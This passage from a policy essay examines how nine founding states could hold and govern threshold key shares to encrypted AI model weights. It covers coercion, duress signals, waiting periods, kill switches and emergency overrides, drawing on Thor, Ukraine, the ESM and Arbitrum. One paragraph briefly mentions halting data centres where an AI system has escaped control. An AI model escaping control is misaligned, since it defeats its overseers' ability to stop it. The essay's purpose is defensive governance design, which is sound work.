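After a coup or an invasion, the new rulers have the device and the people who know its passcode. One share can't unlock anything by itself, so a junta would probably gain most by withholding it, perhaps until the other founders recognised the new regime. An invader from outside the project might want to use the share as the first of the six needed, or might withhold it to keep a rival's system off. The other eight states can refresh their shares to disable the captured one, but first they have to agree that the government has fallen.

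A state that seizes the data centres on its own territory wants the other founders to use their keys, because the stored weights are encrypted and a model that is already running will eventually need a new permission. The state is therefore likely to put pressure on the governments that can grant one. It also has an interest in stopping the other founders from using their kill switches.

### One member with leverage over eight

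Suppose an outsider pressures all nine founders, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of giving in. The outsider gets six shares about once in 16,000 attempts. The United States already has one share, so it needs only five of the other eight governments to open the weights, and three to keep them shut. The table shows the United States' chances as its leverage grows.

| Chance that each government gives in | Chance that the US can open the weights | Chance that the US can keep them shut |
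|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.04% | 3.8% |
| 30% | 5.8% | 45% |
| 50% | 36% | 86% |

A threshold protects the project well against someone who can coerce only one or two members. It protects much less against a member that all the others depend on for defence or trade. The table probably overstates the protection in that case, because the governments' decisions are not independent. A government that expects five others to give in gains nothing by resisting and may suffer for it. The United States could encourage governments to give in by offering better terms to whoever signed first.

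Forethought's voting rules would add to American leverage. Most decisions need a simple majority of votes, so the United States, with 52 per cent, could settle them alone. Major decisions need wider agreement, and these include deployment and the choice of laboratory but not the budget or the allocation of computing time. The United States could therefore delay computing time for researchers from a founding state that refused to sign.

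If the American government took over the half of the data centres in the United States, it would gain chips on which it could train another model, unless those chips also checked for members' signatures. It would not gain the encrypted weights. Any six of the other eight founders could carry on with the data centres outside the United States, and short-lived permissions would limit how long the seized machines kept running the existing model.

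The others have some leverage too. Forethought suggests they might bring the United States into the project by threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment or to supply China instead. They could repeat those threats later to resist pressure. But a Dutch ban on exporting lithography machines would also hurt the Netherlands, and each government would prefer that another make the sacrifice.

### Being unable to comply

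Many shops fit their safes with time locks and put up a notice that the staff can't open them. The notice matters as much as the lock, since a robber who knows that threats won't open the safe has less reason to make them. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling made the general argument that weakness can be a strength in bargaining, and that someone facing a threat may be better off without full control of their own assets.

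A state can split its key share among three custodians so that any two can reconstruct it. A kidnapper who catches one custodian then gets nothing usable. The government should announce this arrangement without naming the custodians, because a kidnapper who doesn't know about it, or doesn't believe it, may still hurt a custodian.

Governments find it harder to make themselves unable to comply. A law could require parliament to approve each use of the key. A stronger ally would then have to press parliament as well as the cabinet, which takes longer and attracts more attention. But a government with a majority can still change the law or win the vote.

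Keeping the custodians in different jurisdictions helps most against a coup or an invasion. If Canada kept one piece of its key in Ottawa, one at its embassy in Tokyo and one at its high commission in Wellington, whoever seized Ottawa would still need one of the diplomats to cooperate. The diplomats could refuse, although the new rulers might threaten their families at home. The arrangement does little against a dominant member with influence in all three capitals. If that member were the United States, Canada would certainly not want to keep a piece in Washington.

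A spare key can undo these protections. Suppose a backup custodian will release Canada's spare share on the prime minister's written request. A coercer then needs to threaten only the prime minister, rather than two of the three custodians. The computer scientists Jeremy Clark and Urs Hengartner describe the same problem with ordinary passwords in *Panic Passwords* (2008). If people can reset a password by answering questions, an attacker will force them to give the answers. For serious uses, Clark and Hengartner see no alternative to resetting the password in a controlled place free of coercion, such as a bank branch.

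A treaty could require several of a state's officials to collect a spare share together in a third country. A government that had honestly lost its share would then have to wait longer for the spare, and might be unable to get it if its officials couldn't travel.

None of these arrangements helps against a coercer who wants the key withheld, because anyone can comply by doing nothing. A spare is useful here, since destroying a custodian's device achieves little if the state can replace the share within a week.

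### Making the coercer wait

A waiting period gives others time to notice that something is wrong. When a custodian asks to use the share, the state's key device could announce a countdown and release the share only after, say, fourteen days, unless the government cancelled the request. The delay has to be built into each member's own device, because if members sent their shares immediately and trusted the operator to wait, the operator would already be able to open the weights.

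How much a delay helps depends on how long the coercer can keep up the threat. Clark and Hengartner contrast a robber at a cash machine, who has to leave before the police arrive, with an employer who tells an employee how to vote in an online election and can watch for weeks. Locking the bank account defeats the robber, but a lock would not defeat the employer. A kidnapper would struggle to hide a senior official's absence for fourteen days. Some coups are also short, and the one in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed within three days. But an occupation or a trade embargo can outlast any delay that the founders would accept.

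The government's power to cancel a release makes ministers new targets for coercion. If one minister can stop the countdown, a coercer who wants the key withheld has to threaten only that minister. Requiring two ministers to cancel would make this harder, but it would also make it harder to stop the release of a share when a kidnapper has coerced its custodian.

The founders can use the delay for routine licences by signing each one two weeks before the current one expires. If a coercer stops someone from signing, the others find out while the system can still run for two weeks, which gives them time to look for the missing custodian or repair the share. The drawback is that the founders' consent is always at least two weeks old when a licence takes effect.

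### Obeying and raising the alarm

A *duress signal* lets a person warn others while appearing to obey. Some burglar alarms have two codes. Both switch off the siren, but one also silently calls the police.

Clark and Hengartner show that this scheme can easily fail. They assume that the coercer knows how it works and can watch the victim type, which is realistic for a system described in a treaty. A coercer who wants to avoid the alarm can make the victim write down both codes, then choose one at random, with a 50 per cent chance of getting the genuine code. A coercer who wants only one genuine result can force the victim to enter both.

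Their remedy against a coercer who can't stay long is to lock the account whenever two different codes arrive within a short time, in either order, and to keep it locked until the coercer has to leave. The duress code must not trigger the lock by itself, because that would show the coercer that it was the duress code.

Key shares create another difficulty for duress codes, because the coercer will see whether the weights unlock. If the duress code produced a false share, the weights would stay locked, and if the members use verifiable secret sharing, anyone combining the shares could identify the false one immediately. A waiting period largely solves this. The normal code and the duress code start the same public countdown, but the duress code also alerts the custodian's government, which has fourteen days to act before the coercer sees any difference.

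Clark and Hengartner suggest giving the victim an almost unlimited supply of duress codes, to protect against a coercer who can keep coming back. The real password is five dictionary words, and any other five dictionary words raise the alarm. Many typing errors produce something that isn't a word, which the system rejects without an alarm. They advise against locking the account after these rejected entries, because a persistent coercer could keep the victim locked out on purpose. Locking an AI key in this way would help anyone who wanted it withheld.

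All these schemes work only if whoever receives the signal is trustworthy. A kidnapped Japanese official can probably rely on the Japanese government. But if the United States is pressuring that government, an alarm sent to the other eight founders also reaches the United States.

Japan could send a duress signal to a few chosen founders, who would have authority to discard its share. This would also make buying a signature less attractive, because the buyer couldn't tell whether the share would count. Clark and Hengartner note the same benefit in elections, where a vote seller can cheat the buyer by using a duress code. The drawback is that any government could sign in public and block in private. Refusals would no longer have to be signed and open, and a member that wanted to extort something could claim to be the victim of coercion.

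### The Thor missiles in Britain

Britain and the United States shared physical control of sixty Thor nuclear missiles in England. The first became operational in 1959, and the last left service in August 1963. Under the agreement they signed in February 1958, Britain would own and operate the missiles, while the warheads would remain in "full United States ownership, custody and control" (UK Government, *Exchange of Notes*, 1958). The British government assured parliament that a launch would require a positive decision by both governments (Hansard, 1958). According to *A matter of joint decision*, a history of British nuclear retaliation procedures, a separate agreement in June 1958 set out how the two governments would consult each other before deciding.

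In the dual-key system that Twigge and Scott (2000) describe in *The Other Other Missiles of October*, orders travelled down separate British and American chains of command. At the launch site, a British officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead.

At first the planners meant to store the warheads separately. Preparing a missile would have taken 24 hours if its warhead was at the main base and 57 hours if it was in a central store, compared with 15 minutes if it was already fitted. British intelligence expected no more than 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so the warheads were fitted to the missiles in May 1960. Christian Herter, the American secretary of state, was told that, as a result, it was hard to claim exclusive custody when "the only real control is possession of one of the firing keys".

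The American key to Britain's Thor missiles was not very secure. In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyhole, and the manufacturer and the US Air Force had to correct the fault on all the missiles. Another officer remembered looking for ways round the dual key as "a game we all played", apparently to find faults. The Thors never had coded locks, and Twigge and Scott think it may not have been impossible for British crews to arm them without the Americans in a crisis. They find it virtually inconceivable that anyone could have overridden the British veto, since only one American took part in a launch.

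No evidence suggests that either country tried to force the other's key, so Thor shows how the arrangement could have failed but doesn't show whether it would have withstood coercion. Britain had both a key and possession of the missile. Once the warheads were fitted, the Americans had little more than a key, which protected them only as well as the lock worked. Britain also had a reason not to cheat, because cheating would have harmed the alliance.

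Eight of the founders would hold similar keys to weights in American data centres. Encryption would give them a much better lock than Thor had, but they would face the same pressure to act quickly. Keeping a readable copy of the weights on hand would save the time it takes to assemble six shares, but it would weaken the protection the keys provide, much as leaving the warheads on the missiles did with Thor.

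A state's key can also end up under one person's control without any coercion. Sir Kenneth Cross, who commanded Britain's bombers and Thor missiles during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, later said that he had repeatedly tried to reach the Air Ministry and got no answer, but a senior member of his staff remembered continuous contact.

### The weapons left in Ukraine

After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory. Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, counts 176 intercontinental missiles with 1,240 warheads, plus bombers and thousands of smaller weapons. Ukraine possessed these weapons but couldn't launch them. Soviet engineers had built the missile forces as a single system, with underground cables leading to Moscow. Launch authority now lay with the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, and Marshal Shaposhnikov,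 who commanded the former republics' joint forces.

An agreement signed in Minsk on 30 December 1991 promised Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan a veto over the use of the nuclear weapons for as long as the weapons remained on their soil, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine, Nuclear Weapons, and Security Assurances at a Glance*. Their leaders and Yeltsin were to decide together over a special telephone line. But in January 1992 Kazakhstan's president alleged to the French foreign minister that Yeltsin had issued a secret decree allowing himself to order a strike in an emergency without consulting the others, according to Sinovets and Budjeryn's *Interpreting the Bomb* (2017).

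Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, feared that his country would suffer retaliation for a strike it had not chosen, and wanted a technical way to block such a strike. In April 1992 the head of a Ukrainian firm that designed missile guidance told him and his defence council that nobody could build a "blocking button" into the system without Russian cooperation. By September Kravchuk had arranged to exchange codes with General Mikhtyuk, who commanded the rocket army in Ukraine. The codes apparently couldn't stop a launch. Ukraine's veto depended on Mikhtyuk consulting Kravchuk after receiving an order from Moscow.

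Russia pressed Ukraine in several ways. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Russian military officials warned that they would treat any interference with the command system as a direct military threat. In January 1992 a Russian newspaper published a leaked letter from Vladimir Lukin, who chaired the parliamentary committee on foreign affairs. He proposed that Russia try to win control of the Black Sea Fleet by threatening to stop ordering from Ukrainian arms factories and by questioning Ukraine's right to Crimea. The United States and its allies also pressed Ukraine by making diplomatic recognition conditional on a promise to disarm.

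Holding the weapons still gave Ukraine bargaining power. The United States wanted to bring into force an arms reduction treaty it had signed with the Soviet Union, and Budjeryn explains that Ukraine could have kept American inspectors out or obstructed the removal of the missiles. Washington had hoped to deal with Russia alone, but in May 1992 it accepted Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as full parties to the treaty. Earlier that year Kravchuk had stopped sending smaller nuclear weapons to Russia, and he resumed only after Yeltsin agreed to let Ukrainians verify their destruction. In January 1994 Ukraine secured compensation for the nuclear material in the warheads, along with loosely worded security assurances. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state that December.

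Sinovets and Budjeryn cite estimates that Ukraine could have gained control over launches within 6 to 18 months, despite lacking the key. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, dismissed the coded locks on the cruise missiles in Ukraine as "gimmicks designed to buy time". Building a lasting nuclear force would have been harder. In 1993 Ukraine's space agency put the cost of building its own missile guidance, uranium enrichment and warhead production at $3 billion, and the newer missiles couldn't hit targets as close as European Russia. Ukraine's leaders said they had never seriously considered taking control, so nobody found out how well the locks would have worked.

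An American government that seized its half of the data centres would have far more technical capacity than Ukraine had in 1992, and less to fear from the other members. But the lock would be harder to get around, because Ukraine could have fitted new controls to a working missile, while no replacement part makes encrypted weights readable. The American government would probably do better to spend those 18 months training another model or pressing five governments for their shares of the key.

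Those governments might settle, as Ukraine did, for money and assurances. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 despite the assurances it had given twenty years earlier. A founder that gives up its share for promises takes a similar risk, because it can't lock the weights again if the others break their word.

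## How would an emergency override work, and who could trigger it?

Suppose hackers find a flaw that lets them copy readable weights out of the project's AI chips. The operator has a repair ready, but the chips accept new software only with signatures from six of the nine founders, and it can't get six. A *break-glass override* would let fewer founders approve the repair, under conditions that all nine had agreed on in advance.

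### From hospital records to AI locks

Tasali, Sublett and Vasserman explain the name as an analogy with breaking a physical barrier to reach emergency equipment, such as a fire extinguisher behind glass or a hospital's crash cart. Anyone can break the glass, but the damage shows that somebody has done it.

Hospitals needed something similar for their computers, because a doctor treating an unconscious patient may have no permission to read that patient's record. NEMA/COCIR/JIRA's *Break-Glass* (2004), a white paper by American, European and Japanese associations of equipment makers, set out a simple form of emergency access. *A Case Study of Break the Glass in Healthcare* describes a hospital's system for protecting genetic information. Staff outside an authorised group see a warning that they may not read the record, but in an emergency they can read it anyway, knowing they will have to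 justify it later.

*Attribute-based Encryption with Break-glass* (Brucker, Petritsch and Weber, 2010) defines break-glass as "the controlled overruling of access control restrictions" and extends it to encrypted data.

A hospital can trust one nurse with this power because misuse usually costs one patient some privacy, while a delay could cost a life. If one founder could open the weights, misuse could harm every member, so an AI treaty needs tighter controls. An override has five parts that a lower threshold lacks:

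- somebody declares an emergency;
- the members may then do only certain things;
- the power expires;
- every member learns that the others have used it;
- somebody reviews its use afterwards.

If the founders simply cut the threshold from six to five, any five could open the weights for any reason, at any time, without telling the other four.

### Stopping, starting and releasing the weights

A mistaken stop is usually easier to correct than a mistaken start. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) suggest that governments may need to shut down a data centre where an AI system has escaped control or somebody is using one for a large cyberattack. They consider a shutdown fairly straightforward while the system runs only in data centres, but perhaps impossible once it has spread to personal computers. They list the technical means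 but don't settle who gives the order.

Forethought leaves open whether one leader alone could use a kill switch. Suppose each leader has a 5 per cent chance of stopping the system by mistake in any year. If any one leader can stop it, the chance of at least one mistaken stop is 37 per cent a year. Requiring two leaders cuts it to 7.1 per cent, and requiring three cuts it to 0.84 per cent. The true risk with two or three would be lower, because these figures treat all mistakes in the same year as simultaneous.

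However, requiring three founders to agree would prevent a government from acting on a danger that only it had noticed. The founders could compromise by letting one founder halt the system for three days, two for two weeks and three for a month. Four founders wouldn't need an override, because they can refuse to sign the next licence.

A halt of this kind would have to disconnect the machines from their users and the internet without clearing the weights from memory. If it cleared them, the machines could restart only after six founders decrypted the weights again, so a three-day halt triggered by one founder could last for years.

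ENS, a service that gives readable names to cryptocurrency addresses, has an emergency council. According to ENS's *Security Council*, the council can cancel malicious decisions by the organisation's voters but can't propose or amend any itself. An attacker who captured the council could cancel every decision, including one to abolish it. To limit that danger, ENS lets anyone remove the council's power after two years.

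An override that starts the system needs stricter conditions, but the founders can still limit it. For example, five of them might sign a licence that lets the system run on named machines for one week, after which the chips would stop running it. The expiry would not undo anything the system did during that week.

Such a limit does not work for releasing the weights, because founders who had a readable copy could keep it after the emergency ended. The override would then amount to a permanently lower threshold.

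The founders would seldom need an override to release the weights. If soldiers were approaching a data centre, for example, the operator could copy the encrypted weights elsewhere without using any keys. A treaty could therefore allow overrides for halts, repairs and perhaps short licences, but not for releasing the weights.

### Who declares the emergency

The states that want to act shouldn't be the only judges of whether there is an emergency. The European Stability Mechanism, which lends to euro countries in financial trouble, gives that decision to two outside bodies. The *Treaty Establishing the European Stability Mechanism* (2012) normally allows a loan only if no country votes against it. Article 4(4) replaces this unanimity rule with a threshold of 85 per cent of the votes cast if the European Commission and the European Central Bank both conclude that failing to act urgently would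 threaten the euro area's economic and financial sustainability.

The Commission and the ECB can trigger the emergency procedure, but they can't vote in it because they attend meetings of the fund's governors only as observers. Either body can also block the procedure, even if all the governments want to use it.

The Roman Republic separated the two roles as well. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) describes how the Senate could ask the two consuls, Rome's chief executives, to appoint a dictator. A consul couldn't appoint himself, so he had good reason to resist unless the danger was real. The dictator served for up to six months. Rome had about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and none exceeded that limit.

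At the United Nations, states that want action can call an emergency session of the General Assembly themselves. The Assembly created this procedure on 3 November 1950, in a resolution known as Uniting for Peace, while the Soviet Union was using its veto in the Security Council to block action on the Korean War. The procedure applies when disagreement among the permanent members prevents the Council from dealing with an apparent threat to peace. The Assembly can then meet within 24 hours at the request of a majority of UN members or of seven Council members (nine since the Council's enlargement in the 1960s). Permanent members can't veto the request.

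Arbitrum, a pair of networks that process transactions for Ethereum users, lets the same people declare an emergency and act on it. Owners of its ARB tokens govern the networks by voting and elect a Security Council of twelve. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* allows any nine members to install new software immediately in "a true security emergency". The Arbitrum Foundation, which supports the networks, usually reports the danger, but the council decides whether it justifies emergency action.

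An AI project could follow the ESM by requiring findings from two bodies that hold no keys, such as its own inspectorate and an independent cybersecurity centre. Forethought's voting rules could undermine that separation, because they let the United States settle most decisions alone. If those included appointing the inspectors, the United States could choose the people who declare emergencies. The founders should therefore make these appointments major decisions, which need the agreement of six founders.

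### Who can still block an 85 per cent vote

Each ESM country's votes are proportional to its shares in the fund. An emergency decision fails if more than 15 per cent of the votes cast are against it. Germany has 26.5 per cent of the votes, France 19.9 per cent and Italy 17.5 per cent, so each of them can block a loan alone. investingLive's *Van Rompuy says individual states can't block ESM decisions* (2012) reports that Herman Van Rompuy, then president of the European Council, said no individual country could do this. On the current figures, his claim is true of only 18 of the 21 members.

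Spain, with 11.6 per cent, needs a partner to block. Belgium's 3.4 per cent is just enough, bringing the total to 15.02 per cent. But if Germany abstains and its abstention doesn't count as a vote cast, Spain's share of the remaining votes rises to 15.8 per cent and it can block alone.

Members of the fund can also block a decision by staying away. At least two-thirds of the members, with at least two-thirds of the voting rights, must be present for every decision, including those made under the emergency procedure. The fund has 21 members, so fourteen must attend. The eight smallest could therefore stop a loan by their absence, although together they have only 2.6 per cent of the votes.

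More generally, if a decision needs a fraction *q* of the votes, a member with a fraction *w* can block it alone whenever

w > 1 − q.

With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could block any decision that needed more than 48 per cent, so cutting the requirement from 85 per cent to a simple majority would not remove its veto. Under the ESM's attendance rule, it could also block a decision by staying away, because the other eight founders would hold only 48 per cent of the voting rights, too few for a quorum.

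Under an 85 per cent rule, the United States would need another 33 percentage points to act. If the other eight founders had 6 per cent each, six of them would have to agree, and any three could block it. The rule would therefore make it difficult for the United States to act but easy for it to stop everyone else.

The ESM suspends a member's vote when the governors rule on a dispute involving that member. If the founders suspended the American vote in an emergency that concerned the United States, each of the others would have 12.5 per cent of the remaining votes. Under an 85 per cent rule, it would then take two objectors to block a decision. But the founders would first have to agree that the emergency concerned the United States, which the United States might not accept. It would be simpler to count founders instead of votes, as is already done with the key shares.

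### Removing the delay instead of the signatures

Arbitrum's Security Council needs nine of twelve signatures for both emergency and routine actions, but emergency actions take effect sooner. A change that token holders vote on typically takes at least 42 days. Routine council changes skip the vote but still go through an eight-day wait, a delay while the networks confirm the decision, and a three-day wait. The confirmation delay is seven days as of May 2026, according to Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), so a routine change takes at least eighteen days.

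The waiting periods give users time to withdraw their money if they dislike a change. In an emergency the council can act at once, so users lose that protection. The council once needed only seven signatures for routine work, as ChainSecurity's *Security Council AIP* records, so emergency action used to be harder to approve than routine work.

Any four of the twelve members can block a decision. The constitution advises voters to elect no more than three from any one organisation, so that no organisation has a veto.

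This approach suits emergencies in which enough people agree but the procedure is slow. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Members* asks members to live in different time zones, stay reachable and take part in drills. Its *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) reports that eleven of the twelve members were available when the Foundation called them to an online meeting in October 2025. Nine governments could arrange the same availability by keeping officials on call. That might make an override with fewer signatures unnecessary in most cases, though it wouldn't help if governments refused to sign.

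### What the override may do

The ESM's treaty lists thirteen kinds of decision that need the governors' unanimous agreement. In an emergency, the 85 per cent vote can replace unanimity for only two of them, granting support and asking the Commission to negotiate the conditions for it. Governments can't use the emergency procedure to raise the fund's capital or admit a new member.

Under Uniting for Peace, the General Assembly can recommend a wide range of actions, including the use of armed force, but it can't order them. In February 2022 Russia couldn't stop the Security Council from calling an emergency session of the Assembly on the invasion of Ukraine. The Assembly then voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw, but Russia kept fighting. A similar rule for AI would let the founders take a blocked decision to a larger group of states. That group's support for the decision might embarrass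 a government that was withholding its key, but it wouldn't unlock the chips.

The Arbitrum constitution limits when the council may use its emergency power but hardly limits what the council may then do. The council can install "any software upgrade" or take other required actions. It had used the power only twice before the election of March 2026, according to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Elections 101*. By early November, it had used the power four more times.

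| Date | What the council did | Time from notice to action |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Repaired two flaws that could have halted the networks | 7 days |
| October 2025 | Changed one setting to stop computers disagreeing about the ledger | 2 hours 7 minutes |
| April 2026 | Froze 30,766 units of Ethereum's currency after a theft | Not given |
| May 2026 | Blocked one message that could have disabled token holders' control of upgrades | 66 hours |
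| October 2026 | Stopped new programs of one type from starting | Not given |
| By early November 2026 | Froze about $30 million after another theft | Not given |

The repairs were narrow, especially the one in May, which made the system reject a single specified message. An attacker's message would have spent seven days in a queue, which gave the council time to act but not to complete the eighteen-day routine procedure. *아비트럼, AI 공격 우려에 스타일러스 신규 활성화 차단…기존 계약은 그대로 작동* (채, 2026) reports that in the October case the council feared attacks using AI and left existing programs running.

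The two freezes required much greater power. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that in April the council briefly replaced a program on Ethereum with a version that could send transactions in somebody else's name. The council used it to move the stolen money to a frozen address and restored the original program in the same operation. The Foundation dates the freeze to late evening on 21 April, but The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared shortly after midnight at the start of that day, so the freeze probably happened on 20 April.

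The power to impersonate the thief lasted for only one operation, but no rule required the council to limit itself to that. Robby Greenfield, replying to the Arbitrum Foundation, asked what would prevent the council from adding the function again for another purpose. According to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), an AI-generated news report, the council apparently used the same method again that autumn for a similar purpose, to freeze money linked to an attack on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Brooks (2026), in *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*, notes that this raised new questions about the council's control of upgrades.

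An override for AI chips would be risky if it let five founders install any software, because they could install a version without the six-signature rule. The chips should therefore accept emergency repairs only to listed components, and the list should exclude the code that checks signatures. If that code had a flaw, five founders could halt the system but would need a sixth to repair it.

A chip can check which component a repair changes, but not what the new code is meant to do. A malicious repair to the chip's memory controls could leak the weights without touching the signature rule. So the outside bodies that declare the emergency should also examine the repair and sign a digital fingerprint of the file. The chips would then reject any other file, even one signed by five founders.

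### When the power lapses

Ackerman proposed his rules for governments responding to terrorist attacks. The executive could act alone for a week, or two at most, until the legislature had met and considered the matter. A simple majority of legislators could then extend the emergency for two or three months. After that, each two-month renewal would need a larger majority. The table applies his percentages to the nine founders.

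| Stage | Majority needed | Founders needed |
|---|---|---|
| First extension | More than 50% | 5 |
| Second | 60% | 6 |
| Third | 70% | 7 |
| Later ones | 80% | 8 |

As the required majority rises, a smaller minority can end the emergency. Ackerman expects this to make a government more careful from the start, since it will soon need its opponents' votes. It also helps legislators who supported the emergency in the first days and want to end it without seeming weak.

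Ackerman prefers this to a fixed end date. Poland's constitution allows an emergency of ninety days and one extension of sixty, after which it must end whatever the circumstances. He argues that such a rule tempts the government to break the law if the danger continues.

Under the six-of-nine lock, five founders could use an override for only one period, because a second would need six founders, who can already act under the ordinary rule. The later stages would be pointless for ordinary licences, since six signatures are enough without an emergency rule that requires seven. They would matter for an override that removed a waiting period, as Arbitrum's does, because six founders couldn't remove it under the ordinary rule. The periods would also need to be shorter than two months, which is a long time to run software that only five founders have approved.

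Rising majorities also work badly when members are unreachable. If a war cuts off three founders, the other six cannot supply seven signatures, so the emergency power ends even if all six think it necessary. They could then ask for a downgrade through a public challenge.

To prevent a government from letting an emergency lapse and immediately declaring a new one, Ackerman would keep the required majority high and lower it in steps over time. The founders could apply the same idea to halts. A founder that had used its three-day halt would need a second founder's support for another within, say, six months.

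### Returning to normal

The effects of an emergency action can outlast the power to take it. Arbitrum's council could impersonate the thief only for a moment, but the money stayed frozen until the token holders decided what to do with it. By December 2026 a vote on returning the Binance money had passed the minimum turnout, with 160.6 million tokens in favour and 150 million required, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). Leaving the final decision to ordinary voters is a useful rule, but it works only if they can still reverse the emergency action, which they could with a freeze but not with a release of the weights.

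An emergency repair shouldn't lapse when the power expires, because that would bring back the flaw. A better rule would shut the chips down after fourteen days unless six founders had signed the repair by then.

The founders also need to cancel any special access they created. OpenEMR's *Emergency Access Procedure*, written for a medical records program, tells administrators to log everything done during an emergency, then delete the emergency account and audit the log. The founders would likewise cancel any temporary signing key and, if a custodian had released a reserve share, refresh all the shares.

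They may have to delay telling the public, though not each other. Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action Transparency Report* (2024) explains that in September 2024 the council distributed its repair without the source code and at first didn't mention that it fixed a security flaw. The council feared that attackers would study the repair and find the flaw before everyone had installed it. The founders could send the full code to all nine governments immediately and publish it once the chips were safe.

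Ackerman would put opposition legislators in charge of the review and require a public report within a year. In an AI project, the founders that had refused or been absent could choose the chair and most of the reviewers. The ESM also makes emergency decisions costly by moving money into a separate reserve to cover losses on the loan. Founders that used an override could similarly pay a deposit, and lose it if the reviewers found there had been no emergency.

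### One repair, five signatures

In the example of the flawed chips, suppose damage to undersea cables has cut off Japan, South Korea and New Zealand. Germany is reachable but refuses to sign, because American engineers wrote the repair and Germany suspects it contains a hidden way to copy the weights. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands want to install the repair, but they have only five of the six signatures they need.

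The table shows what would happen under each rule. The United States again has 52 per cent of the weighted vote, and the others have 6 per cent each.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Six of nine | Fails with five signatures |
| Six, or all who remain, after a public challenge | Fails, because all six reachable founders must sign |
| Arbitrum's three-quarters, which is seven of nine | Fails with five signatures |
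| ESM's 85 per cent, with equal votes | Fails with 83.3 per cent |
| ESM's 85 per cent, with weighted votes | Passes with 92.7 per cent |
| Uniting for Peace, with two-thirds of those voting | Passes, but only as a recommendation |
| Five signatures and two outside findings | Passes |

The weighted vote would pass only because Germany has so few votes. If the United States refused instead of Germany, the vote would fail with 37 per cent.

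Under the last rule, the founders could proceed as follows:

1. Any founder uses its three-day halt, which disconnects the machines and leaves the weights in memory.
2. The inspectorate and the cybersecurity centre separately confirm the flaw, examine the repair and sign its fingerprint.
3. All nine governments receive the code, with copies for the missing three delivered to their ambassadors.
4. Five founders sign, the chips install the repair and the operator reconnects the machines.
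5. After fourteen days the chips shut down unless a sixth founder has signed.

This works only if the chips can install the repair without restarting, because a restart would clear the weights from memory. The founders would then have a repaired system they couldn't run until Germany or one of the missing three agreed.

The override takes away some of Germany's protection, because four founders can normally stop a repair, but the override lets the other five go ahead for two weeks without their consent. The five include the United States, which the lock is partly meant to restrain. The treaty could refuse to count the signature of the country whose engineers wrote the repair, but the five would then have only four valid signatures, and the flaw would remain.

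Germany could still use its own three-day halt after the first halt ended, giving its engineers time to read the code before the machines reconnected. If they found a hidden function, Germany could show the inspectorate and ask it to withdraw its finding. If they found nothing, Germany could sign and make the repair permanent.

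## Do emergency overrides stay exceptional?

The five founders who repaired the chips without Germany would have learned that five signatures are enough. The next time a sixth signature is late, they may declare an emergency sooner. If this becomes a habit, the override will be the normal way to approve repairs and licences, and the six-of-nine rule will no longer protect the other four founders.

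### Emergency access in hospitals

The best evidence on whether emergency overrides stay exceptional comes from hospitals, where computers record who opens which patient's file. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital whose staff could invoke an exception to open records outside their usual permissions. Staff did this so often and so widely that Rostad and Edsberg did not regard it as exceptional.

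A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, gives figures for a Norwegian study that is probably this one. Staff opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves, and about 45 per cent of users did so. (The review also gives a figure of 12,298 staff, but it is unclear whether that means those users or everyone with access.) A record counts even if staff authorised themselves once and opened it normally a hundred times, so the first figure is not the share of all accesses that were exceptions.

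Staff seem to have needed exceptions because the normal rules didn't fit their work. Norwegian hospitals mainly grant access by role, but a patient's treatment can involve people in several departments. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a Norwegian doctoral thesis, explains that care is often too unpredictable for strict rules and recommends permissions that follow the course of a patient's treatment. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a simulation, points to the considerable time staff spend unblocking information they need for everyday work.

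Frequent exceptions also make it harder to catch improper ones. In the same simulation, auditing every exception at a large hospital would not be feasible, and checking even a few per cent would be a great deal of work. Norway's auditor general, Riksrevisjonen, later examined four hospital trusts and found that they had no systematic checks on staff access. In two of them, employees had borrowed each other's usernames and passwords, so access could be logged under the wrong person's name.

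Healthcare providers used emergency access to Australia's national health record 205 times in March 2019, according to the national audit office, ANAO. That was only about 0.1 per cent of all accesses. The figure had been 80 the previous July, but Australia had since begun creating records for everyone who didn't opt out, so the rise may only reflect the larger number of records. However, the patient had set a restriction that could be overridden in only 8.2 per cent of emergency access cases.

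The two countries' figures measure different things, but the gap between them is so large that the ordinary access rules probably explain part of it. In Australia, every registered provider involved in a patient's care can normally see the record, and patients had put an access code on only 0.1 per cent of records, so staff seldom met a barrier. Staff in the Norwegian hospital often met one and got used to bypassing it.

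Most of the Australian misuse looks like confusion. *My Health Record Emergency Access*, by the privacy regulator OAIC, describes a survey of 150 general practices and 150 pharmacies, chosen because the central log showed they had used emergency access in 2022. Of those that replied, 65 per cent said they hadn't used it. Fewer than 13 per cent reviewed their access logs. Asked for their reasons, 65 respondents said the patient had consented, which can make an access lawful but doesn't make it an emergency. Some staff had used the function to look at their own records. Only 5 per cent gave no lawful reason, but people who didn't know their organisation had used emergency access can't reliably say why it was used.

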